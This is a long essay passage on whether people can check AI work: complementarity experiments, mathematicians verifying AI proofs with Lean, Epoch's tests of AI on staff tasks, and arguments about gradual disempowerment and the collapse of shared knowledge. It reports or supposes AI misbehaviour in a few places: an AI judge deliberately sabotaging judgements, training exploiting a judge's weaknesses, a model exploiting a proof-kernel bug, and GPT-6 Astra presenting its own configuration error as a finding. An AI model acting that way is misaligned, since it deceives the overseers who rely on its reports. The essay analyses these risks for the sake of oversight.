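By a later round of the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters had more practice, and their average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Even showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because developers would have to keep adjusting the help as people and models change.

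How well people can check an AI also depends on the task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, found that assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than unaided reviewers or the AI alone. The reviewers judged one legal requirement at a time, which may have made each recommendation easier to verify. By contrast, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reading a long record of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences.

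### Choosing between the answers automatically

A developer could instead collect the two answers separately and use a rule to choose between them. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. When 62% or fewer agreed, they used the majority answer from people instead. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where this applied, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people were right 71.3% of the time.

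The rule raised accuracy on all the sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, although people alone were right on only 80.6%. Showing people the evidence raised it to 91.3%. This directly answers the objection, because less accurate people improved the result where the AI was weakest. However, Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off with the same sentences they measured the gain on, and some of the raters who saw the evidence had practised in earlier rounds.

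Later studies had less success. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, which could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

Some rules did help a little. Choosing whichever side gave the more consistent answers raised accuracy across all test questions from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. A perfect chooser would have reached 79.1%.

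To get closer to that figure, a rule has to recognise the questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right. Sonnet's stated confidence was only a rough guide. It was higher for the right answer in about 73% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, compared with 50% by chance. Models can also be consistently wrong. On 39 questions about unsafe household instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the people were right, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Another rule always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 Gemini errors that the people could have corrected.

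Shi and colleagues also had an AI model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, based on patterns from the study by Xu and colleagues. This did no better on average than using the AI alone. The patterns may not have carried over to safety questions.

If people answer only the questions the AI is unsure about, they will miss the mistakes it makes confidently. Comparing human and AI answers to every question can expose those mistakes, but people then have to answer every question, and someone has to investigate the disagreements.

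Combining two sources is also hard when the quality of one is unknown. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied people who use an AI's predictions without knowing exactly how accurate it is. They proved that these people can be sure of benefiting if the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to their own. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the benefit is certain only when this overlap is small compared with the AI's skill and the people's own uncertainty.

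In two forecasting datasets, people and GPT-5 models tended to err in the same direction, with error correlations of 0.96 in one and 0.22 in the other. Byun and Wilder tried prompts designed to make the models reason differently from people, but only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation.

### Paid raters and selected questions

Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues were online workers who earned about $15 an hour. They were not selected for expertise and could not discuss the questions with each other. Specialists would probably have caught more of the AI's errors in their own fields, as the groups of five doctors did with medical cases. Colleagues who confer can also explain their objections, though they may talk one another out of a right answer.

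The raters described as unaided may also have had help. The instructions for most of the datasets that Shi and colleagues inspected did not say whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did. Some may have asked a chatbot, as many of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies did even after being told not to. If so, people who really worked alone might be more independent of the models than the correlation of 0.41 suggests.

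The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a dataset because models already did too well on it. The questions were therefore not a random sample of what people ask AI, and the figure of 347 errors per 1,000 is partly a result of how they were chosen. If an AI made only ten errors per 1,000 answers, checkers could correct at most ten, and their objections to right answers could easily outnumber those corrections.

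Mistakes in the answer keys can also affect the results, because the researchers accepted datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be wrong. For the questions about users' preferences, raters did not see the earlier conversation, which the user had seen, so some of their "errors" may be reasonable judgements.

### Why keep people if the AI is more accurate?

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI judges become more accurate. During training, a model may learn to exploit weaknesses in an AI judge that people may not share. People are also the authority on what people want. Finally, a capable enough AI judge might deliberately sabotage its judgements, and developers have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI.

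None of these reasons requires people to be more accurate than AI on average. A model could deliberately misjudge one dangerous plan and still score better than people on a thousand ordinary questions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as something human–AI work either achieves or does not. If developers judge complementarity by average accuracy, a team that prevents a disaster but makes several harmless mistakes could fall short.

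Jain and colleagues warn that if AI alone consistently outperforms people working with AI, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions. That follows if accuracy is all people contribute. But their own argument about sabotage suggests that people should also check whether AI deserves trust, because a developer cannot learn this from the AI's judgements alone. To do this, people need to be able to evaluate the AI's work even when they could not have done it themselves.

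## Mathematicians checking AI proofs

AI models have proved theorems that specialists had tried to prove for decades. Mathematicians have to judge the proof itself because, unlike the doctors and raters, they have no answer of their own to compare it with. They also have to check whether someone had already solved the problem.

### Solutions that already existed

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote in October 2025 that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation",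 because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them.

Weil deleted his post, and Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the episode an embarrassing blunder. Finding forgotten papers is still useful. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind later solved four of the listed problems and found old solutions to nine more. Checking the ten solutions for mistakes would not have exposed Weil's error, because a proof from an old paper can be valid. Bloom could correct Weil because he knew that "open" on his own site meant only that he hadn't come across a solution.

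Other users of the site have made the same kind of correction. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution of an open Erdős problem by AI alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto and his friend Liam Price had more success in January with a different problem. Nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify the logic.

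Experts' objections can also be wrong. In November 2025 Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, thought he had found a flaw in an argument by Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service. Van Doorn explained the argument and Tao accepted it. They could settle the dispute without relying on each other's reputation because both could inspect the same steps.

Checking a proof takes time from people who understand the subject, and AI can produce proofs much faster than those people can read them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who can't verify the output now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI wrote and checked, and that "no human is going to read it". Price, who says he can't verify the solutions himself, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check each one. That copy may make the same errors as the first, so he and Barreto also look for mathematicians willing to read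 the results.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on questions whose answers nobody has published, so a model cannot look them up. For the first batch, described in *First Proof* (2026), the organisers chose ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already proved the answers and posted them online in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the organisers released the solutions. The organisers set no rules on how people could use AI and did not grade the attempts, so the first batch produced no official score.

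*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second batch as a formal test of four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs that academic teams built to call publicly available models. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. Four systems attempting ten problems could produce up to 40 proofs, so the organisers needed as many as 80 to 120 expert judgements for quite a small test.

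*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) then tested AI checkers on the same proofs, using the referees' reports as the standard for correct judgments. The researchers left out one of the four systems because each of its proofs contained many errors. They also blocked the First Proof website so that the checkers could not copy the referees. Before looking for errors, the checkers had to confirm that each proof addressed the assigned problem.

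The person who contributed each First Proof question already knew a solution, which gave the referees an advantage that mathematicians don't have when no one has solved the problem.

### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Checking an AI proof with Lean involves five steps:

1. A person or an AI translates the definitions and the statement of the theorem into Lean.
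2. A person or an AI writes the proof in Lean.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. If any step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.
4. Someone confirms that the proof contains no placeholders for missing parts and no extra assumptions.
5. Someone who knows the subject reads the translated statement and definitions to see whether they say what mathematicians meant.

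Software can do most of the fourth step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports this check for ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. The main files contained no placeholders and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The release also included files for checking the proofs again with a separate kernel.

The fifth step still needs a person. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. The correct statement is that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. A careless translator might instead write that for every n there is a number p such that, *if* p and p + 2 are both prime, then p is larger than n. Choosing p = n + 1 proves this trivially, because n + 1 is always larger than n. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the result,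 which noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target", has no bearing on how many twin primes there are.

Definitions can cause the same problem. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula that is undefined in ordinary mathematics can have a value in Lean. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that formal verification can show that you implemented what you wrote down, but not that you wrote down the right thing.

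For the third step, however, the kernel is an excellent independent check. It was not trained on human writing or a model's output, and a confident tone has no effect on it, so there is no obvious reason for it to make mistakes on the same proofs as the model. Suppose a model's proofs are wrong one time in ten, and the kernel accepts every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million. The chance that an accepted proof is wrong is then about one in nine million. If even one translation in a thousand is faulty, nearly all the remaining risk is in the translation, so people should spend their time checking that.

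The same AI can write both the proof and its Lean version without weakening this check, because the kernel tests the steps in the same way whoever wrote them. A second chatbot, by contrast, may accept the first one's mistake. But a model that makes enough attempts could find a bug in the kernel by chance and exploit it. A second kernel written by other people reduces this risk, though Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that separately written programs can share faults.

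Lean can also check proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take about 48 years. The original Riemann hypothesis can be stated in Lean in only a few lines, using the standard library's definitions.

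### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

A unique game has many variables, each taking one of k values. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, a constraint might require that x − y leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. If some choice of values satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. Choosing a value for one variable fixes the values of all the variables connected to it, and there are only k values to try.

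The conjecture is that, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of games: those in which the best choice satisfies almost all the constraints but not every one, and those in which even the best choice satisfies only a tiny share. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

This has consequences for many practical-sounding problems. One is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly higher share is NP-hard.

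According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026), three computer scientists who were also making progress on the question rushed to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Experts still had great trouble reading OpenAI's paper. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet, although some, including this one, had a Lean version.

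His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier results without explaining how they got around known obstacles. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

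Without Lean, this would be a poor way to check the proof. A reviewer who needs an AI to explain an AI's argument may adopt its mistakes, as some dermatologists did after seeing CORA's answer. Lean had already checked the proof, so a bad explanation could mislead Moshkovitz about why the theorem is true, but not about whether it is true.

She also noticed things that a proof checker does not test for. The proof used a completely new kind of code, and she still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. She pointed out that OpenAI had also proved the main consequences without relying on the conjecture.

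Not all the released proofs had Lean versions. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean is good at catching sign errors because it rejects steps that don't follow from earlier ones. We can't infer from the withdrawals how many of the other manuscripts contain errors, since one day is very little time to examine 722 manuscripts.

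### Verifying, simplifying and judging a result

People can sometimes check a proof that they could not have found. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as towns that need a cable. Their method makes no random choices, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades.

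The three credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Simplifying a proof can be a further check, because someone who wants to remove a step has to understand what it does. It also helps later readers check or use the result. Van Doorn works in a similar way on Erdős problems. He says AI models are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but the proofs he writes from their ideas are simpler, more general and easier to read.

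Authors can combine this work with a formal check. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cites the spanning-tree result and includes Lean files for its own shortest-route results.

Experts also have to work out how much a theorem matters, which a reader can't learn from a formal proof. The best earlier method that used no random choices would take less than five times as long as the new one on any network that could ever exist. The new result therefore answers an important theoretical question but will hardly make computers faster.

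On the same day, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released a proof of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers. Mathematicians had long regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The two proofs appear to use similar techniques, and models from different companies often make the same errors, so agreement between the proofs would be limited evidence on its own. But both came with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers much stronger certification than journals normally demand.

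He then had to judge what the result implied for P ≠ NP, which it does not prove. He raised his confidence from 95% to 96%. Another expert might have chosen a different number, and they could not have used Lean to settle which was right.

Aaronson is impatient with people who reject AI proofs because the Lean version differs slightly from the version in ordinary language. Many such differences are harmless, but the faulty twin-prime statement also differs from the correct one by only a few words. Only someone who understands both versions can tell whether a difference matters.

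### Work without a proof checker

Most work people give to AI has no statement that a kernel could check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work.

In October 2026, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

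In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This error would have been hard to spot from the final report alone. The 22% figure was correct, so a program that checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, and a researcher had to ask why the answers were missing.

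A month later, Epoch published results for six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top place on the index therefore did not mean a model's work could be used without a person checking it.

Benchmarks can miss such shortcomings because they often use tasks that are easy to grade automatically. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer produced a clean chart.

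Asking a model to grade its own work may not help much. GPT-6 Astra had set the faulty limit itself and still treated the missing answers as a finding, so it might well have approved its own report. Price's fresh copy of a chatbot has the same weakness.

The hand grades reflect the standards of one small organisation, so another employer might rank the models differently. Two graders who disagree about a graphic also can't settle the matter by running it through a kernel, as they could with a Lean proof.

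### How many experts oversight needs

A proof checker greatly reduces how much experts have to read. If two or three referees read each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, as in First Proof, they would write 1,444 to 2,166 reports, many on arguments as hard to read as the Unique Games proof. If every proof had a Lean version, people could confirm the results by reading only the statements and the definitions behind them. To guard against a bad translation, two specialists could separately translate a statement into Lean, then use Lean to prove that the two versions are equivalent.

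This still takes someone who understands the particular field and can read Lean, or who works closely with someone who can. An expert in graph theory could not vouch for the statements of all 372 problems, which came from geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. This oversight needs a few people in each of many fields, and checking whether a result is new needs people who know the older literature.

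Without a proof checker, reviewing ten times as many AI reports to the same standard takes experts ten times as many hours. Reviewing a random sample takes less time but gives little information about rare errors. If experts check 100 randomly chosen reports and find no serious mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the reports contain one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 reports without finding a serious mistake.

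Those experts also have to be good enough to recognise the mistakes. The online raters in the study by Shi and colleagues were about as accurate as the AI, and their objections were weak evidence. Epoch's staff could apply a stricter standard because they do the same work themselves. If they stop doing it, they may lose some of that ability, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have.

Mathematics may also lose some of its most experienced checkers. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to concentrate on his work. Neither needs to solve Erdős problems to check a proof, but people who no longer follow a subject are less likely to notice that a result is old or a statement is slightly wrong.

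Developers could reduce the need for experts by turning more of their questions into formal ones. For instance, a programmer can specify that a payment system must never create money, and a proof checker can check a proof that the system meets that specification. If AI can produce proofs with little effort, it is also easier to correct a specification and try again. But nobody has agreed on a formal definition of what makes an AI's advice honest or its plan safe. Until they do, people who understand the advice or the plan will have to judge it.

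## The gradual disempowerment argument applied to expert communities

People who can judge an AI's work will remain available only if someone has a reason to train them, employ them and ask for their opinion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, and that AI may end this need. The paper's hypothesis is that people would then lose influence over their institutions step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

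### The three premises

The first premise is that institutions such as markets and governments serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people's labour, taxes and cooperation may matter more. A government that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive.

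"Gradual Disempowerment" cites "rentier states" as evidence. Their governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue, so they can be less attentive to citizens. Norway exports a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, so a government's need for its citizens can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and a state that had never needed its citizens might not have become one.

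The second premise is that competition favours replacing people with AI. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Even the expectation of automation can reduce investment in human skills, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and hospitals expect AI to read X-rays in ten years, fewer students will train as radiologists and fewer hospitals will pay for their training. The resulting shortage of radiologists increases the need for AI.

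The third premise is that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies to support everyone, but people would then depend on the state for their income when it no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The response *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* praises the point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, a limit that would disappear if AI did the work.

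In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous and keep voting, but their wishes have little effect on what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer get basic necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

### What the paper says about experts

Kulveit and colleagues mention research as a field where similar arguments might apply, but they do not analyse it. They cover the legal system as part of the state, and they do not discuss colleagues as a check on AI answers. Applying their argument to expert networks requires further claims:

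| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Competition favours replacing human judgement with AI | The paper |
| People invest less in skills they expect AI to take over | The paper |
| AI takes over the roles of coworkers and advisers | The paper |
| Officials may need more AI to review an AI's decisions | The paper |
| Colleagues catch mistakes partly because people need to ask them things | Extension |
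| Each person who stops asking leaves others with a weaker network | Extension |
| With weaker networks, people are slower to notice that they are losing influence | Extension |

The extension mainly concerns the first premise. Informal networks form because people need help from their colleagues, not because anyone wants to check AI answers. The colleagues notice mistakes along the way, so if people stop needing help, much of this checking will stop too.

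The last claim in the table concerns an obvious objection to the paper, that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure on one institution weakens the others that might have resisted. Extending the argument to expert communities raises a further difficulty, because problems are noticed by people who know the subject and see the work, as Rudge did with the Deloitte report.

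One of the two arguments can also hold without the other. Mathematicians could lose influence while their network stayed intact, if they went on discussing AI proofs with each other but nobody outside the field waited for their verdict.

### How sensible choices can weaken a network

A network of colleagues is partly a shared good, because its members benefit from conversations they took no part in. Someone who asks an AI instead of a colleague saves time, but most of the harm from the lost conversation falls on others who would later have needed the network.

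In an example with invented numbers, ten people work in an office where asking colleagues and answering their questions takes each person 60 minutes a week more than asking an AI. Each person who takes part exposes mistakes and passes on knowledge, which saves everyone in the office, including that person, 15 minutes of rework.

| Who takes part | Rework avoided per person | Extra time spent | Net gain per person |
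|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 150 min | 60 min | 90 min |
| Nine, for each of the nine | 135 min | 60 min | 75 min |
| Nine, for the one who left | 135 min | 0 | 135 min |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who leaves gains 45 minutes a week, however many others have already left, and the other nine lose 135 minutes between them. If everyone leaves for that reason, each person ends up 90 minutes a week worse off than when all ten took part.

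This result depends on how much time the network saves. If each person's participation saved every member only five minutes, ten participants would save each member 50 minutes, but each would spend 60 minutes participating, and the office would be better off without the network. As AI makes fewer mistakes, colleagues have fewer to catch, so a shrinking network isn't by itself evidence of harm.

Leaving also benefits a person only if they can still use the others' help. If colleagues stopped helping anyone who never helped them, someone who left would save 60 minutes but lose 150. A small team can withhold help in this way, but a public site such as Stack Overflow, which has lost nearly all its new questions, lets everyone read the answers.

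In a real office, the first departures might do little harm because several people know the same things. A later one might remove the only person who understands the old payroll system, and the others might not realize this until the system fails.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies a similar problem mathematically. In its model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn gain both, and the general knowledge they gain adds to a stock that everyone can use later. But each person's contribution to the stock is too small to benefit that person, so people make the effort only to help with their own case. An AI that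 gives good advice about the case leaves them less reason to learn.

Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, e the effort each person makes, I the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ the amount that a unit of effort adds. The stock in the next period is then given by

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + λIe) + Σ²

Here Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less useful. If Σ² is 1 and X is 0.1, people have to add about 0.011 to keep X constant. If X is 0.01, they have to add only about 0.0001. So when little knowledge is left, a tenfold drop in X cuts the effort needed to maintain it about a hundredfold.

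But people also make less effort when there is less general knowledge, because learning about their own case is then less useful. Near zero, the payoff from effort falls with the square root of X, so a tenfold drop in X divides the payoff by about 3.2. Whether knowledge recovers depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 4, effort falls by a factor of 3.2⁴, or about a hundred, which just matches the fall in the effort needed. Knowledge recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and disappears if it is above 4, because effort then falls faster than the effort needed.

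If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is moderately accurate, a community can therefore end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. A more accurate AI raises the starting stock needed to avoid collapse. Beyond a certain accuracy, the stock collapses however large it was at the start, and the long-run stock can drop suddenly as accuracy passes that point.

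With an elasticity below 4 there is no such trap, but better AI advice still reduces general knowledge. Under a further technical assumption, improving the AI beyond a certain level of accuracy makes people worse off in the long run. More effective pooling of what people learn always helps.

### How far to trust the model

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical". They cite falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as evidence that AI can reduce shared knowledge, but the decline does not show that effort is elastic enough for a collapse. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it would be only 1 under the common economic assumption that the cost of effort rises with its square.

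*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption no longer holds in mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that specialists could not. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to let AI add some knowledge of its own. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but better personal advice still lowers it.

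Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical people in each period and no overlapping generations. Robbins argues that adding the grandmothers studied by evolutionary anthropologists would change the model's stability results. In an expert network, the equivalent might be a senior colleague who teaches newcomers whether or not they benefit from doing so. But experienced contributors have been leaving Stack Overflow too, so these colleagues may not always stay.

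The model also leaves out the main concern about AI errors, because users in the model know exactly how accurate the AI is and give its advice the right weight. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not do this without feedback. If users' colleagues also catch errors that the users miss, losing those colleagues would do harm that the model does not include.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less precise by adding random noise, or withhold it until general knowledge recovers. A patient would then get worse advice today so that others had better knowledge later. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible and recommends pooling more validated human knowledge instead. It describes the harm to shared knowledge as a credible risk, not a guaranteed catastrophe.

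Relying on one AI for every subject may also harm learning. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models systems that combine many people's information. They found that specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment they considered. Replacing these with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

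### Teams that stop understanding each other

Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis simulated how individual, shared and AI knowledge affect one another in a team over five years. According to McCombs School of Business' *AI*, a typical simulated team with AI became 12.5 times as productive as it was at the start, but its productivity began to fall after six months. Three years later, it was three times the starting level. After five weeks, the team was already losing shared knowledge faster than it was gaining it.

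People learn less in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, while in the team simulation they learn their own jobs so quickly that they stop understanding each other's. Anderson adds in *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse* that AI can also take over tasks that used to build a team's shared knowledge. Either change would make colleagues a weaker check, because even an excellent specialist can't spot a mistake in work they no longer understand.

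The figures depend on the settings chosen for the simulation, which draws on earlier work with software teams. Even after the fall, the team was three times as productive as it was at the start. To know whether AI had harmed the team, one would have to compare it with a team that had worked without AI for the same length of time, since that team would also have learned.

In separate research on programming, Anderson and other colleagues found that organisations with less experienced workers should rely on AI less. Beginners get more help from it at first but are less able to spot the problems it creates for later.

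### Narrower methods in science

Scientists could keep talking to each other and still become a poorer check on AI answers if they all worked in the same way. Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* of two kinds of "monoculture". In one, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. In the other, AI tools replace people with different backgrounds and points of view. Scientists may then believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can help them test.

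For example, researchers who study loneliness might have an AI analyse millions of online posts and stop interviewing people. Their studies would then miss lonely people who never post. Even if ten such studies agreed, they would be weak evidence about those people, because all ten would have left them out. Scientific American quotes researchers as saying that many kinds of minds working on a problem are more likely to spot false assumptions.

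Messeri and Crockett also discuss proposals to have AI suggest hypotheses, stand in for human participants, analyse data and review papers. If similar models did all four jobs, the model reviewing a paper might well share the mistakes of the model that suggested its hypothesis. More accurate models would not bring back the methods scientists had abandoned.

Their article is a warning based on earlier research, not a measurement of how far methods have narrowed. They do not oppose all use of AI in science. AI could also widen a field's methods by helping researchers use techniques they never learned.

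### The pace of institutional change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by AI's capabilities. They regard institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags far behind invention in high-stakes fields.

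If they are right, the second premise of the disempowerment argument takes effect slowly, and people have time to respond. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Organisations would therefore still need experts for open-ended work, whatever their competitors did.

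This objection is stronger for formal checks than for informal ones. A hospital has to change its rules to drop a required second opinion, and a journal has to change its policy to replace its referees with AI. But an employee can ask a chatbot instead of a colleague without anyone's permission, and in one large survey most regular users said they now do. Informal checking could therefore shrink quickly while official procedures stay the same.

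Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In an expert network, resilience could mean keeping enough people who can find and fix mistakes that get through. However, they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, citing bans on AI legal advice as an example. On this view, an organisation should look for better ways to catch errors rather than force people to ask colleagues as they used to.

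*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that these scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. If AI still needs new human knowledge to improve, as Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their main model, a collapse of that knowledge might also slow AI's progress.

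### People who had no expert to ask

The title of Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a sceptical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, hints at the opposite possibility. AI might give people more control over their lives, especially those who never had a network of experts. A tenant who asks an AI about an eviction notice because they can't afford a lawyer had no expert check to lose. If they would otherwise have guessed, even an assistant that is sometimes wrong may be a great improvement.

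Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They note that AI can offer mentoring, therapy and teaching on a scale that people never could, and they count this among the reasons people will adopt it.

When people without experts to ask turn to AI, they also take nothing away from existing networks, at least at first, unless they are beginners who would otherwise have joined one. Someone who asks basic questions on a public forum this year may be answering other people's questions in five years. A beginner who asks only an AI may never get to know the people who would have drawn them in.

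### What to measure

Several observations would help to show whether expert networks are weakening in a harmful way:

| What to measure | Result that supports the argument | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that auditors find in finished work | More errors in groups that consult each other less | No more errors, or fewer |
| Contributions to shared knowledge after a random half of teams get a better AI | A large fall in those teams | Little change, or an increase |
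| Who has moved their questions to AI | Mostly people who also used to answer others | Mostly people with nobody to ask |
| Required reviews, such as second opinions | Organisations drop them or leave them to AI | Organisations keep or improve them |
| Training places in jobs that AI can partly do | A fall long before AI can do the whole job | Steady or rising numbers |

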